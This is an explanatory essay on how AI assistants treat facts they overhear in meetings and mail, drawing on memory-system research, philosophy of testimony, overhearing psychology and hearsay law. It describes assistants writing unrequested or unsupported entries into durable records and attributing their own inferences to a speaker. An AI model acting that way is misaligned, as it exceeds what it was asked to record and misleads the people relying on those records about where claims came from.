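# When an AI assistant should act on, and record, facts it overheard

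## What it means for an assistant to overhear something and write it down

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as answering questions, drafting documents, searching files, keeping calendars and updating databases. Many assistants now work in places where people talk to one another rather than to the assistant. They transcribe meetings, read mail threads, draft notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient and keep memories of the people who use them. Along the way they pick up information that nobody told them or asked them to keep. Some of it is useful, and ignoring all of it would make an assistant less useful. But some of it consists of guesses, jokes or plans that later fell through, which cause errors in patient notes, police reports and other records when software enters them as fact. The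 practical question is how sure an assistant should be before it acts on or records something it overheard, and how the record should show where the information came from.

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. In a recorded meeting, Sam says to Lee, "I think Priya's moving to the Leeds office in March." The assistant transcribing the meeting also keeps the company's staff directory. Nobody has asked it to do anything about Priya.

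### From the conversation to the store and back

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes a loop in which the model works out what its goal requires, takes a step, looks at the result and repeats until the job is done. Tools are functions the model can call to read and change things outside the conversation, such as a mailbox or a staff directory. Memory lets it store information and recall it in later sessions. Without memory, it has only its training and its context window, the text it can process at one time.

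Sam's remark would pass through four steps. First, the assistant reads the remark as text that software has transcribed from the audio, often with a speaker's name on each turn. The meeting agent in *Jarvis* (2026) does this live, and after every turn a model judges whether there is anything worth contributing. Second, the assistant decides whether the remark is worth keeping and in what form. Third, it writes the remark down by calling a tool that adds or changes an entry. Fourth, when somebody asks weeks later where to send Priya's new laptop, the system retrieves the entry and places it in the context window, and the model answers from it. By then, the entry may be all the model has from the meeting.

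Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the loop into two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, M_t the memory, g_t the current goals and a_t the action. R retrieves from memory, π chooses the action, and U updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's response o_t and any reward r_t. In a well-designed system, as well as appending, U summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. R can return only what U kept, so no later step can recover a detail that U drops unless the system also keeps the raw record, as Du advises for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions.

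Du also separates episodic memory, which holds particular events, from semantic memory, which holds general facts without the events they came from. If a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, semantic memory may keep only the line "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". According to Du, most current systems use crude rules of thumb to turn events, such as Sam's remark, into general facts, such as the entries in a staff directory.

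### Told, overheard and inferred facts

A told fact is a claim that someone stated to the assistant as true. An overheard fact is a claim the assistant came across in speech or text that nobody addressed to it or gave it to record. An inferred fact is a claim that nobody stated but the assistant concluded from what it heard or read.

The same words can be a told fact for one listener and an overheard fact for another. Sam told Lee that Priya is moving to Leeds in March, and the assistant overheard. If Sam had turned to the microphone and said, "Priya's moving to Leeds in March, please note that," the assistant would have a told fact. If Lee replies, "Then we'll need someone new on the Hartley account," and the assistant concludes that Priya runs that account, it has an inferred fact, which may well be true but which neither Sam nor Lee said.

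An assistant can overhear people by reading their messages. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page for the company's chatbot, lists content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on. Much of what is in a mailbox is messages people wrote to each other.

A durable record outlasts the conversation, and other people, or the assistant in later sessions, rely on it. Patient charts, customer databases, staff directories and the assistant's own long-term memory all qualify. The context window does not, because its contents vanish when the session ends. A meeting transcript is also durable, but it records only what people said. If Sam tells the meeting where Priya works and is wrong, the transcript is still accurate, but a staff directory updated from Sam's remark is not.

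Whether a fact counts as overheard therefore depends partly on where the assistant would record it. If Lee has asked the assistant to take minutes, everything said in the meeting is material for the minutes, but Lee has not given it anything to record in the directory. An assistant with access to both could easily treat permission for one as permission for the other.

Models do not reliably distinguish speech addressed to them from speech they overhear. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tests this with 400 cases in which the wearer of a voice device sets a context and a command follows. In one version, the wearer speaks the command. In the other, a bystander speaks the same words from further away, after a short pause, and the right response is silence. Of six models without special training, the best stayed silent for 14% of the bystanders' commands. One model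 picked the right tool for 96% of the wearer's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystanders', so it interpreted the words correctly but made almost no distinction between speakers. After fine-tuning on similar cases, an open model stayed silent for 91.3% of the bystanders' commands and still obeyed every nearby command from the wearer. The voices were synthetic, and the test changed speaker, distance and timing together, so the scores do not measure speaker recognition alone. The test also used commands, whereas Sam made a statement. Still, if a model obeys a stranger's command as if it were the user's, there is little reason to expect that, without help, it will separate facts it was told from facts it overheard.

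### Writes that someone ordered and writes the model chose

An ordered write is one that a person asked for, while an inferred write is one that the model made on its own judgement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four channels by which text reaches an agent's long-term memory, and sorts them by what triggers the write and what determines its content. Of the four, only explicit instruction produces an ordered write. The right-hand column applies the scheme to Sam's remark.

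| Channel | What sets it off | What settles the content | The Priya case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember or record | The command itself | Lee says to the assistant, "Put Priya down for Leeds from March" |
| Standing policy in the system prompt (the operator's background instructions) | Any incoming text that might fit the policy | The model's judgement of what fits | The policy is "save relevant information", and a change of office looks relevant |
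| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | A summarising prompt and the model's summary | The summary of the meeting keeps "Priya to Leeds in March" |
| Experience turned into procedure | A completed task, a recovery from an error or a user's correction | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The assistant saves a routine: when a colleague mentions a move, update the directory |

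An assistant makes an inferred write when it decides for itself to save a fact, even if the user stated that fact directly. For example, when a user mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe, the user has told the assistant the fact, but the assistant decides whether to save it. An overheard fact can only be recorded through an inferred write, because once somebody tells the assistant to record it, the fact is no longer merely overheard.

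Researchers who have counted memory entries found that assistants saved far more on their own initiative than on request. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found an explicit request behind 84 of them, about 4%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that 4.64% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan followed a command. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they counted requests phrased in other ways as the system's own initiative. Including those requests could raise the share of requested entries by a few points, but could hardly make them the majority.

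Both audits concern an older design, which OpenAI calls saved memories. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the system that replaced it, describes saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember. Judging by the audits, most of those cues were not instructions. The newer system runs in the background, draws on many conversations at once and is designed to work without requests. For users who have it, the assistant normally adds to memory by inference.

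The audits also show that ChatGPT sometimes records more than the user said. Dash, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate how well each entry followed from what the user had written. With the user's full history as evidence, 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased the user, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the low ratings are unfair to ChatGPT because the rater could not see files that users had uploaded, but others reflect real leaps. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", for example, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, though the user might have been choosing music for someone else. Zaman and Hoque give medical examples in which a question about a passing symptom was recorded as a lasting trait, such as a "persistent dry cough". They did not count such cases, so it is unclear how common they are. In all these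 cases the user was talking to the assistant. When an assistant overhears a remark, it has less evidence to work from and has to infer more.

### Overhearing agents

In *Overhearing LLM Agents* (September 2025), Zhu and Callison-Burch named and classified assistants that listen to people talking among themselves and help from the background. They took the term "overhearing" from early-2000s proposals for computer networks in which one program monitored the messages between others and offered suggestions. In their version, the agent takes in audio, text or video of a human conversation, and the users never see its running output. The agent communicates with them only through tools, typically by showing a suggestion that they can accept or dismiss.

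The taxonomy has six dimensions. Three concern the user: what activates the agent (it may run all the time, wait for a button press, follow a rule such as "during calendared meetings", or process a recording afterwards), what kind of input it takes, and what device delivers its suggestions. The other three concern the system's design: whether a task must happen in real time, whether it runs in the foreground as a suggestion or silently in the background, and whether it is read-only or read-write.

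A read-only task changes nothing. If the agent hears colleagues discussing dates and brings up the user's calendar, the worst result of mishearing is that the user looks at the wrong week. A read-write task changes something that later tasks depend on. If the agent hears the group settle on Tuesday at three and books it, everyone who later checks the calendar finds that hour taken. Changing Priya's directory entry is also a read-write task.

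Zhu and Callison-Burch expect false positives, so they recommend that users be able to check a suggestion at a glance, dismiss it easily, edit it and undo it. This is sensible, but it only helps when somebody sees the suggestion. Their example of a background task is an agent writing to its memory, which shows nobody a suggestion. These safeguards therefore don't cover writes to memory, even though those writes are lasting.

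The harder problem is working out what people intend. When a user tells an assistant to update Priya's entry, the assistant can ask "From which date?" and get an answer. An overhearing agent has to infer what people want without asking them, because they are busy with each other. It has to guess whether Sam would want the directory changed at all, and whether Lee is about to change it anyway. Not asking is partly a design choice, since the agent could send a question after the meeting. But answering takes attention, and if an agent asks about every passing remark, people will soon ignore its questions.

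A model that overhears a conversation can mistake itself for a participant. *First Steps Towards Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu, Osgood and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes an early experiment in which models followed 41.5 hours of Dungeons & Dragons, a spoken role-playing game in which one player, the Dungeon Master, narrates and voices the minor characters. One of the agent's jobs was to display those characters' lines on a screen. Most of the models that worked from a transcript tended to answer the players as if the players had been speaking to them. GPT-4o made 1,154 wrong suggestions on this task when working from text, against 199 when it heard the audio. In one case, the text version combined the Dungeon Master's aside, a character's line and another player's question into a single speech by the character. These models are old now, but the cause of the errors remains, because a transcript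 without speakers' names and tones of voice lacks what a model would need to tell one speaker from another.

### What the assistant can do about Priya

The assistant that heard Sam has five courses open to it.

- It can ignore the remark. If the move is real and the company wanted it in the directory, this leaves a missed entry.
- It can use the remark once. When Lee asks it, later in the same meeting, to plan a visit to Priya in April, it can ask whether to look at trains to Leeds, and keep nothing afterwards.
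- It can ask Sam, Priya or whoever is responsible for postings. This takes up somebody's time, and a question to the wrong person could spread news that is not yet public.
- It can make a provisional note, an entry marked as unconfirmed, which stays apart from the established facts until someone confirms it or it expires.
- It can change Priya's entry.

Suppose it changes the entry, to "Priya, Leeds, from March". Every word of that comes from the meeting, and four things have gone missing.

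The directory entry leaves out who said this, so a reader cannot tell whether Sam runs the Leeds office or picked it up in the lunch queue. Many memory systems discard this information by design. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading systems on simulated workplace conversations, and the best answered 46.0% of questions correctly, only slightly more than the 43.2% for a plain keyword search. The scores are low partly because the test included only questions that a baseline system had failed. The paper also attributes the failures to designs that assume a single user and overwrite the older of two conflicting statements. If Priya says on Monday that she is staying and Sam says on Tuesday that she is going, such a system keeps Sam's version because it came later.

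The hedge is gone as well. Sam said "I think", and the directory has no column for that.

The addressee matters too. If Lee is Priya's manager, Lee would probably have corrected a mistake, so Lee's silence is some evidence that Sam was right, but it isn't if Lee only joined last week. Some recent research systems keep this kind of information. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) describes one that stores a graph of who said what to whom, and *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes one that keeps the speakers' exact words alongside the facts it derives from them.

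Last, the entry presents the move as settled, though Sam's remark left that open. "Priya's moving" could describe a signed transfer, a pending application or a hope she mentioned over coffee. This is separate from the hedge, because Sam could be quite certain that Priya has applied. The entry can also become more misleading over time. OpenAI describes its newer memory as revising "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That is helpful if the user did go. A directory that revised Priya's entry in the same way would show in April that she had moved to Leeds, based only on one remark from Sam and a change of month.

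## Whether overhearing a claim is weaker evidence than being told it

When Sam told Lee that Priya was moving to Leeds, the assistant heard the same words at the same time. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning how people learn from what others say, have argued for decades about whether someone in Lee's position has better reason to believe a claim because it was addressed to them. Psychologists have tested whether people who listen in understand as much as the person addressed, and courts have rules about when second-hand words may count as evidence. Their work suggests that being the person addressed does little in itself to give someone a better reason to believe a claim. But an overhearer is more likely to misunderstand the claim, and less likely to find out if the speaker takes it back.

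### The assurance view and the evidential view

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that telling people something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Edward Hinchman defended a similar position the same year. Here is how the argument for this "assurance view" applies to Sam and Lee.

1. When Sam tells Lee that Priya is moving, he does more than produce a sentence. He invites Lee to take his word for it and accepts responsibility towards Lee for its truth.
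2. That responsibility is itself a reason for Lee to believe him. It is not evidence, because evidence counts whatever anyone intends, whereas Sam can only give an assurance on purpose.
3. Sam gave his assurance to Lee and to nobody else.
4. Lee therefore has a reason to believe the claim that someone listening at the door lacks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the second step with a fingerprint in a shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it. Hinchman adds that the listener must recognise that the speaker intends to give them a reason to believe, and that this recognition must be what gives them the reason. Critics reply that children cannot understand such intentions about intentions until they are five or six, yet learn from their parents long before then.

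On the evidential view, Sam's words support the claim because people in his position who say such things are usually right. Anyone who hears the words and knows as much about Sam as Lee does has the same reason to believe the claim, no matter whom Sam was speaking to.

Both sides now argue over a case from Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008). Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building, but Earl is eavesdropping when Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Ben is right and has excellent grounds for his claim. Kate and Earl know the same amount about his reliability, and neither has any reason to doubt what he says. Lackey concludes that Earl has as good a reason to believe Ben as Kate does.

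Hinchman and Angus Ross, an earlier defender of the assurance view, point out that Kate may resent Ben if he turns out to be untrustworthy, and that Ben may feel slighted if she refuses to believe him. Neither is true of Earl in the same way. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, accepts that these differences are real but denies that they bear on belief. The paper argues that accepting Ben's invitation to trust him gives Kate a practical reason to do so, because practical drawbacks and threats can outweigh it. If someone threatened to hurt her unless she stopped trusting Ben, for example, she would have good reason to stop, though the threat would not make the affair any less likely.

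Moran compares telling with promising, which also gives one person a claim on another. Schmitt answers that a promise binds even someone who made it irresponsibly, whereas a careless assurance is a poor reason to believe anything, as Moran himself accepts. If Ben offers to answer for the consequences of being wrong, that doesn't give a better reason to believe him, because he could make the same offer after choosing what to say by flipping a coin.

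Moran also replies that Earl's reason depends on Kate's. If Earl overheard someone say, "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain," he would not know whether the speaker was describing the weather or practising vowels, so he could not begin to ask whether the speaker was reliable. He learns about the affair only because Ben was telling Kate about it. Schmitt points out that this would be just as true if Earl's reason were ordinary evidence. He also imagines someone who overhears an answer to a question and later discovers that the speaker was sitting an exam, and so was not assuring anyone of anything. The overhearer might trust the answer less on learning that the candidate was a beginner, but would not conclude that it had been no reason at all.

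Paul Faulkner's version of the argument does bear on whether the claim is true. Kate can reason that Ben knows she is relying on him and will take more care because of it. Earl cannot, because Ben does not know he is there. In *Trust and Testimony*, Nickel (2012) replies that people can trust someone who is unaware of their trust. He gives the example of a hotel owner who posts accurate prices on a travel forum, knowing that hardly anyone believes such posts. A guest who has heard that the owner is honest can trust the prices, and resent the owner if they are false, without thinking that anyone's trust made the owner careful. In the same way, Earl can trust Ben to be truthful with Kate.

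The evidential view has the stronger argument about Earl. But Lackey gives Earl all of Kate's background knowledge and removes every reason for doubt, and real overhearers seldom have those advantages. Faulkner is also partly right, because an overhearer benefits from whatever care the speaker takes for the addressee. People take less care over small talk than over an official notice, and Sam had no idea that a staff directory might depend on what he said.

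The dispute is harder to settle when the speaker is not addressing anyone. Lackey holds that people can gain knowledge from an overheard soliloquy. In her example, a listener comes to believe that a man committed a murder because he seems to describe it while talking to himself. Nickel objects that the man is already a suspect, so the listener may be using his words as a clue rather than taking his word for it. He also doubts that private speech is always assertion, since the speaker may be raving or wishing. Assistants meet the written equivalent when they read someone's private notes. "Leeds in March" in Priya's notes could record a decision, a daydream or a weekend trip, and she had no reason to make clear to anyone else which she meant.

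### Believing a claim and holding the speaker to it

Benjamin McMyler argues that a soliloquy lacks something essential to testimony because it isn't addressed to anyone. If Sam tells Lee something and someone challenges it, Lee can pass the challenge on by saying, "Ask Sam, he told me." Someone who overheard a soliloquy cannot do this, because the speaker never took responsibility for the claim. This difference concerns who has to defend the claim, not whether it is likely to be true.

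In Nickel's example, Bob falsely tells Anna on a date that he is divorced from the woman he still lives with. In a second version, Bob never tells Anna this, but she secretly reads it in his text message to another woman. She may suffer just as much from believing it, but she cannot complain that Bob tried to manipulate her, because he was manipulating somebody else. Nickel argues that the right to complain belongs first to the target of a wrong, whether or not that person trusted the wrongdoer. For example, the owner of a stolen bicycle may resent the thief without ever having trusted him.

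He uses norms of privacy to explain why the addressee has a right to question the speaker. Earl cannot walk in and ask Ben how Ben knows, because Earl was not supposed to be listening. An assistant that everyone in the meeting knows about is in a better position than Earl, because speakers who know about a bystander may not mind if the bystander understands them.

When a claim goes into a record, it matters who is responsible for it. Suppose the assistant overhears Sam say that Priya is in Leeds and updates the directory, and a colleague then sends her laptop there and it goes missing. If Sam had asked for the update, he would have to explain himself. Since he didn't, he can fairly reply that he was making conversation. An entry that names Sam as its source correctly states where the claim came from, but readers could easily think he had vouched for it. The assistant chose to treat his remark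 as settled, so the responsibility lies with whoever let it make that choice.

### Hearing every word and understanding less

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues showed that real eavesdroppers, unlike the philosophers' one, often don't understand everything they hear. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) summarises Clark's account of the roles people can have in a conversation. Side-participants belong to it even when nobody is addressing them, while overhearers have no rights or responsibilities in it. An overhearer is a bystander if the speakers know about them, and an eavesdropper if they listen secretly or at a later time. A minute-taker who has no chance to interrupt is an overhearer, and on this scheme so is an assistant that silently transcribes a meeting.

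Schober and Clark (1989) compared addressees with overhearers on a matching task. One person, the director, describes a set of tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric shapes, so that a partner, the matcher, can put an identical set in the same order. The figures have no agreed names, so the pair must invent some, and the matcher can ask questions until both are satisfied. Overhearers attempted the same task but could only listen. They identified the figures less accurately than the matchers did, even when they heard every word from the start, and those who began listening late did worse still.

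The late listeners had missed the rounds in which the pair settled what to call each figure. A full recording would have included those rounds. But the overhearers who listened from the start still did worse than the matchers. They could not ask questions, and the director moved on once the matcher had understood, whether or not the overhearers had.

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, who rely on that design to work out what the speaker means. If the company has two offices in Leeds, Sam can say "the Leeds office" to Lee, provided they have only ever dealt with one. The assistant, overhearing this, would have to guess which office Sam meant. Speakers seem to recognise that overhearing is not enough, since Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that speakers giving descriptions went back to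 longer ones for a new partner who had merely overheard the earlier rounds, but kept their short ones for a partner who had been a side-participant.

Jean Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately when they listened to two people talking than to one person giving instructions, perhaps because a partner's questions prompt a second description of each figure. Lee's questions could help an assistant in the same way, if Lee happened to ask the right ones.

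Researchers use tangrams because the shapes are hard to describe, so the gap is probably smaller for a plain statement such as Sam's. It may be large for a remark like "she's taking that over from him after the March thing", and colleagues often talk this way.

Human overhearers also remember less of a conversation than its participants do. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, studied 20 groups of three young adults. Two of them talked for five minutes while the third sat equally close and played computer chess, and they rotated until everyone had overheard one conversation. They then watched a 20-minute video and took a surprise test, writing down as much of each conversation as they could, including who said what. Speakers recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed, addressees 23% and overhearers 12%. Most of what the overhearers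 recalled was accurate, but they named the wrong speaker for 10% of it, against about 4% for people who had taken part. Because the overhearers were playing chess, the experiment cannot separate the effect of overhearing from that of distraction.

An assistant with a transcript does not forget the words in this way, and its mistakes about who spoke come mainly from the software that labels the voices. But Schober and Clark's overhearers also had all the words, and models have shown the same problem they did. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on conversations in which people matched real objects. Human overhearers got better as a pair discussed the same objects repeatedly, but the models did not. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) gave models the different maps held by two speakers and tested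 whether they mistook what was on the maps for what the speakers had established between them. Some models overestimated how much the speakers had come to understand each other. An assistant with the company's calendar and directory open could make the same mistake about Sam and Lee.

### What courts do with second-hand words

Brown-Schmidt and colleagues quote from a murder trial in which a witness said he had heard the accused bragging about the shooting to other people in a car park. Asked whether the accused had been talking to him, he said no. American courts generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own words as evidence, whoever the defendant was addressing.

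The hearsay rule in the US Federal Rules of Evidence applies equally to claims a witness was told and claims a witness overheard. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. If the parties to a trial disputed where Priya worked, Lee's testimony that "Sam told me she was moving" would be hearsay, and so would Sam's words in the transcript of the assistant, which only overheard them.

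Lawyers traditionally name four dangers in hearsay: perception, memory, sincerity and ambiguity. Sam may have misread an email about the move, or remembered it wrongly. He may have been insincere, or he may have used "moving" to mean that Priya would spend a month in Leeds. If Sam were a witness, a lawyer could question him under oath on each point. Lee and the assistant face the same dangers, but Lee could have asked Sam "How do you know?" on the spot.

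A related rule lets ordinary witnesses testify only about matters they have personal knowledge of. The assistant's recording is first-hand evidence that Sam spoke, but not that Priya is moving. Sam may not know about the move first-hand either. Suppose Priya's manager told a colleague, the colleague told Sam, and Sam told Lee. The law calls this hearsay within hearsay and requires an exception for each of the three statements, because each could have introduced a mistake.

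Courts do admit routine business records, even though they contain many out-of-court statements. The federal rule requires, among other things, that the information came from someone with knowledge, at or near the time of the event, and that the business regularly made such records. The reasoning is that people who record wages or deliveries for a living are practiced at it, and that their mistakes would hurt the business. But the exception normally covers only information from people whose job was to supply it. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court ruled out a policeman's report of a road accident because it relied on statements from bystanders, who had no business duty to report anything. Unless Sam handles postings, he is like those bystanders. Copying his remark into the directory doesn't make it as reliable as the other entries, though readers will assume it is.

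The comparison with courts is less helpful for deciding what to do with a second-hand claim. A judge applying the hearsay rule admits a statement or excludes it, but an assistant can also note it provisionally or ask someone about it. Excluding hearsay makes sense partly because the parties can often call the original speaker instead, and partly because jurors may give second-hand statements too much weight. An assistant that ignored everything second-hand would be of little use in an office, where people learn most things from one another.

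English civil courts are a closer model. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they admit hearsay and then decide how much weight it deserves. They consider, among other things, whether the party relying on the statement could reasonably have called the speaker as a witness, how soon after the event the speaker made it, how many people it passed through and whether anyone had a motive to mislead. An assistant could ask the same questions about Sam's remark, but it would still need a way to turn the answers into a probability.

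### A joke, a hypothetical, a bluff and a withdrawn plan

Both sides of the philosophical dispute accept that it matters what a speaker is doing with the words. People who assert something present themselves as having good grounds for it, while people who speculate do not. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, concludes that the further a remark falls short of assertion, or the less sure the hearer is that it was an assertion, the more the hearer needs to know from elsewhere before relying on it. Goldberg imagines a speaker so careful that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions, so that someone who knows her record can learn from her guesses. Likewise, the hedge in Sam's "I think" matters little if Sam's guesses have nearly always turned out right, but a good deal if Sam is a stranger.

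Suppose Sam had said, as a joke, "Priya's moving to Leeds, she can't live without their coffee," and Lee knows that Priya spent last week complaining about the coffee there. The assistant might also recognise the joke if it heard the laughter or had heard the complaints, so it mostly lacks context. But Sam was talking to Lee and would notice if Lee took the joke seriously, whereas nobody is checking whether the assistant does. The assistant may also overhear speech that doesn't come from anyone present, like the film dialogue that ended up in a police report.

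A listener can mistake a hypothetical for fact later in the conversation. "Say Priya moves to Leeds in March. Who takes Hartley?" is clearly hypothetical. But when Lee says ten minutes later, "So in April we're two people short," nothing in that sentence shows that it still depends on Priya moving. An assistant that looks for facts one sentence at a time will record a staff shortage. This has little to do with overhearing, because a colleague who came in late could make the same mistake even if Lee was speaking to them.

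Someone who is told a bluff may be worse off than someone who overhears it. Suppose Lee tells a supplier on the phone, "We've had an offer of £40,000 from someone else," when there is no such offer. The supplier has Lee's assurance, but is also the person Lee is deceiving. The assistant can search Lee's mail and find no sign of one. If it instead takes the statement at face value and records a rival offer in the purchasing database, the entry will be false, even though it came from a clear statement by the assistant's own user. Nickel's account of trust allows for such cases. Earl may assume that Ben is being truthful with Kate only while he has no reason to think otherwise, and a negotiation is such a reason.

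In the last example, Sam says that Priya is moving and a minute later adds, "Actually, no, that fell through." An assistant that waits until the end of the meeting to record anything can take both remarks into account. One that writes after every turn has to notice that the second remark cancels an entry it has already made. But suppose Sam only learns that evening that the move is off. He will probably tell Lee, since he gave Lee the wrong information, but he will not tell the assistant, because he does not know that it relied on him. This supports part of the assurance view. Sam's responsibility towards Lee may not make his claim more likely to be true, but it makes Lee more likely to hear if it turns out to be false, which matters a great deal for a directory that people will still be using in April. The story of Ben, Kate and Earl leaves this out because it stops once Ben has spoken.

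Some of these weaknesses come from missing context. If the assistant had everything Lee had, including a clean recording, the speakers' names and jobs, and last week's conversations, it would get most jokes and hypotheticals right, and might see through some bluffs. But Sam would still have chosen his words for Lee, the assistant still could not ask what he meant while he was talking, and any correction would still go to Lee. More data will not remove these weaknesses because they come from overhearing itself, but the assistant can remove them by asking Sam after the meeting whether the move is confirmed and whether it should go in the directory. Sam then knows what depends on his answer and whom to tell if the plan changes, so if he says yes, the assistant has been told the fact rather than overhearing it.

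## Keeping apart what was said, what was read and what was guessed

To ask Sam after the meeting whether Priya's move is confirmed, the assistant has to know that the news came from Sam. That is easy an hour later but much harder in May, if somebody asks why the directory names Priya as the lead on the Hartley account. Sam may have said so in a meeting, the assistant may have read it in a mail thread, or it may have guessed from Lee's remark that they would need someone new on Hartley. The entry reads the same in every case, but if the assistant guessed, there is no speaker or writer to go back to.

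### How people judge where a memory came from

Psychologists call this task source monitoring, and most of them use the framework from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993). It covers a range of mistakes, including eyewitness errors, taking fiction for fact, and cryptomnesia, in which people take someone else's idea for their own. Its central claim is that memories rarely include a record of their origin, so people have to infer it from what they remember.

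*Monitoring what is real*, a later study, lists the kinds of clue people might use to work out where a memory came from: the time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio. People can also use general knowledge, so someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined it.

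These inferences often fail. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the 1993 paper, gives the example of telling a joke to the person one heard it from. More seriously, a witness may confuse seeing the defendant holding a knife with hearing about the knife afterwards. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* points out that people can also remember an event but not who spoke. The speaker's identity is the most important detail for a directory entry based on a meeting.

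Reality monitoring is the special case of telling one's own thoughts apart from things that came from outside. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them. This difference holds only on average, so someone who carefully planned an email but never sent it may later be sure they did.

A language model working from text has few of these clues. A sentence that Lee spoke and a sentence that the model wrote both reach it as text, with no sound or setting attached. The model can tell them apart mostly by the layout of the transcript, which shows whose turn each sentence belongs to. That should make the task easier for a model than for a person as long as the transcript is in its context window, but models have done badly even then.

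### Whether models recognise their own words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a memory test that psychologists use on people. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two were Meta's Llama models. On each trial, the model either saw two words and had to copy the second, or saw only the first and had to think of a second. It later had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the researchers) or "internal" (its own).

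In the first experiment, the question came straight after each pair. All six models recognised every word of their own, unsurprisingly, since they had just produced it. Their accuracy on supplied words varied, mainly because of miscopying: a model that had replaced the supplied word with another was much more likely to get the source wrong. Miscopying did not explain every error, though. Gemma 3 12B named the right source for every supplied word it had copied correctly when it did all the steps of a trial in one reply, but for only 53.5% of them when the researchers spread the same steps over several turns.

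The second experiment added a delay. The models first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half with supplied words and half with blanks to fill in. They were then shown the first word of each pair again and had to identify the source of the second. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, attributing most of their own words to somebody else.

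The 76% overstates how well the models could tell supplied words from their own. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own, and several of the models leaned that way. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Since the two kinds of word were equally common, an answer of "external" was right only about 55% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, whichever answer they favour. It was close to zero for most models, so they could hardly tell the difference. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored about 2 in the shorter version of the test.

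The delay was also very short by the standards of human memory research. The pairs stayed in the same conversation, so the models only had to look back and check whether there had been a blank. The researchers left the context length at their software's default setting. If the longer runs exceeded it, the models would have lost access to some early pairs, but this is unlikely to explain the poor results with only 10 pairs.

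In some runs, the model received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. This removed the lean towards "external" but did not improve average accuracy, which stayed almost the same overall and was now about 57% for both kinds of word. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B began to call its own words external and the supplied words internal. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate in the shorter test, but its confidence became a worse guide to accuracy, because it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Without feedback, confidence had been only very slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

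In earlier research with closely related word pairs, people also tended to remember imagined words as words they had seen, though they scored well above chance.

For an assistant in a meeting, this bias towards "external" is more dangerous than the opposite one. Suppose the assistant infers from Lee's remark that Priya runs the Hartley account, and later has to say where it got this. If it behaves like most of these models, it will probably answer that somebody in the meeting said so. It would then be reporting its own inference as something it overheard, and inventing a speaker for it. If it mistook Sam's words for its own guess instead, it would at least be more cautious.

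These were small or older models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and a test with single words is very different from a test with claims about colleagues. A newer study that includes leading models suggests that the problem has shrunk unevenly. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests models on household scenes and separately measures how well they work out what is true and who had access to which evidence. A 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen got 93.1% of the facts right, but only 33.8% of the entries about who had access to them. When the researchers supplied the information about access, Claude's accuracy on what each person believed rose from 71.2% to 92.3%. Gemini was close to perfect with or without it. The study does not test whether models recognise their own words, but it shows that even a strong model can get the facts of a situation right and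 lose track of who knows them.

### When a document and the model's training agree

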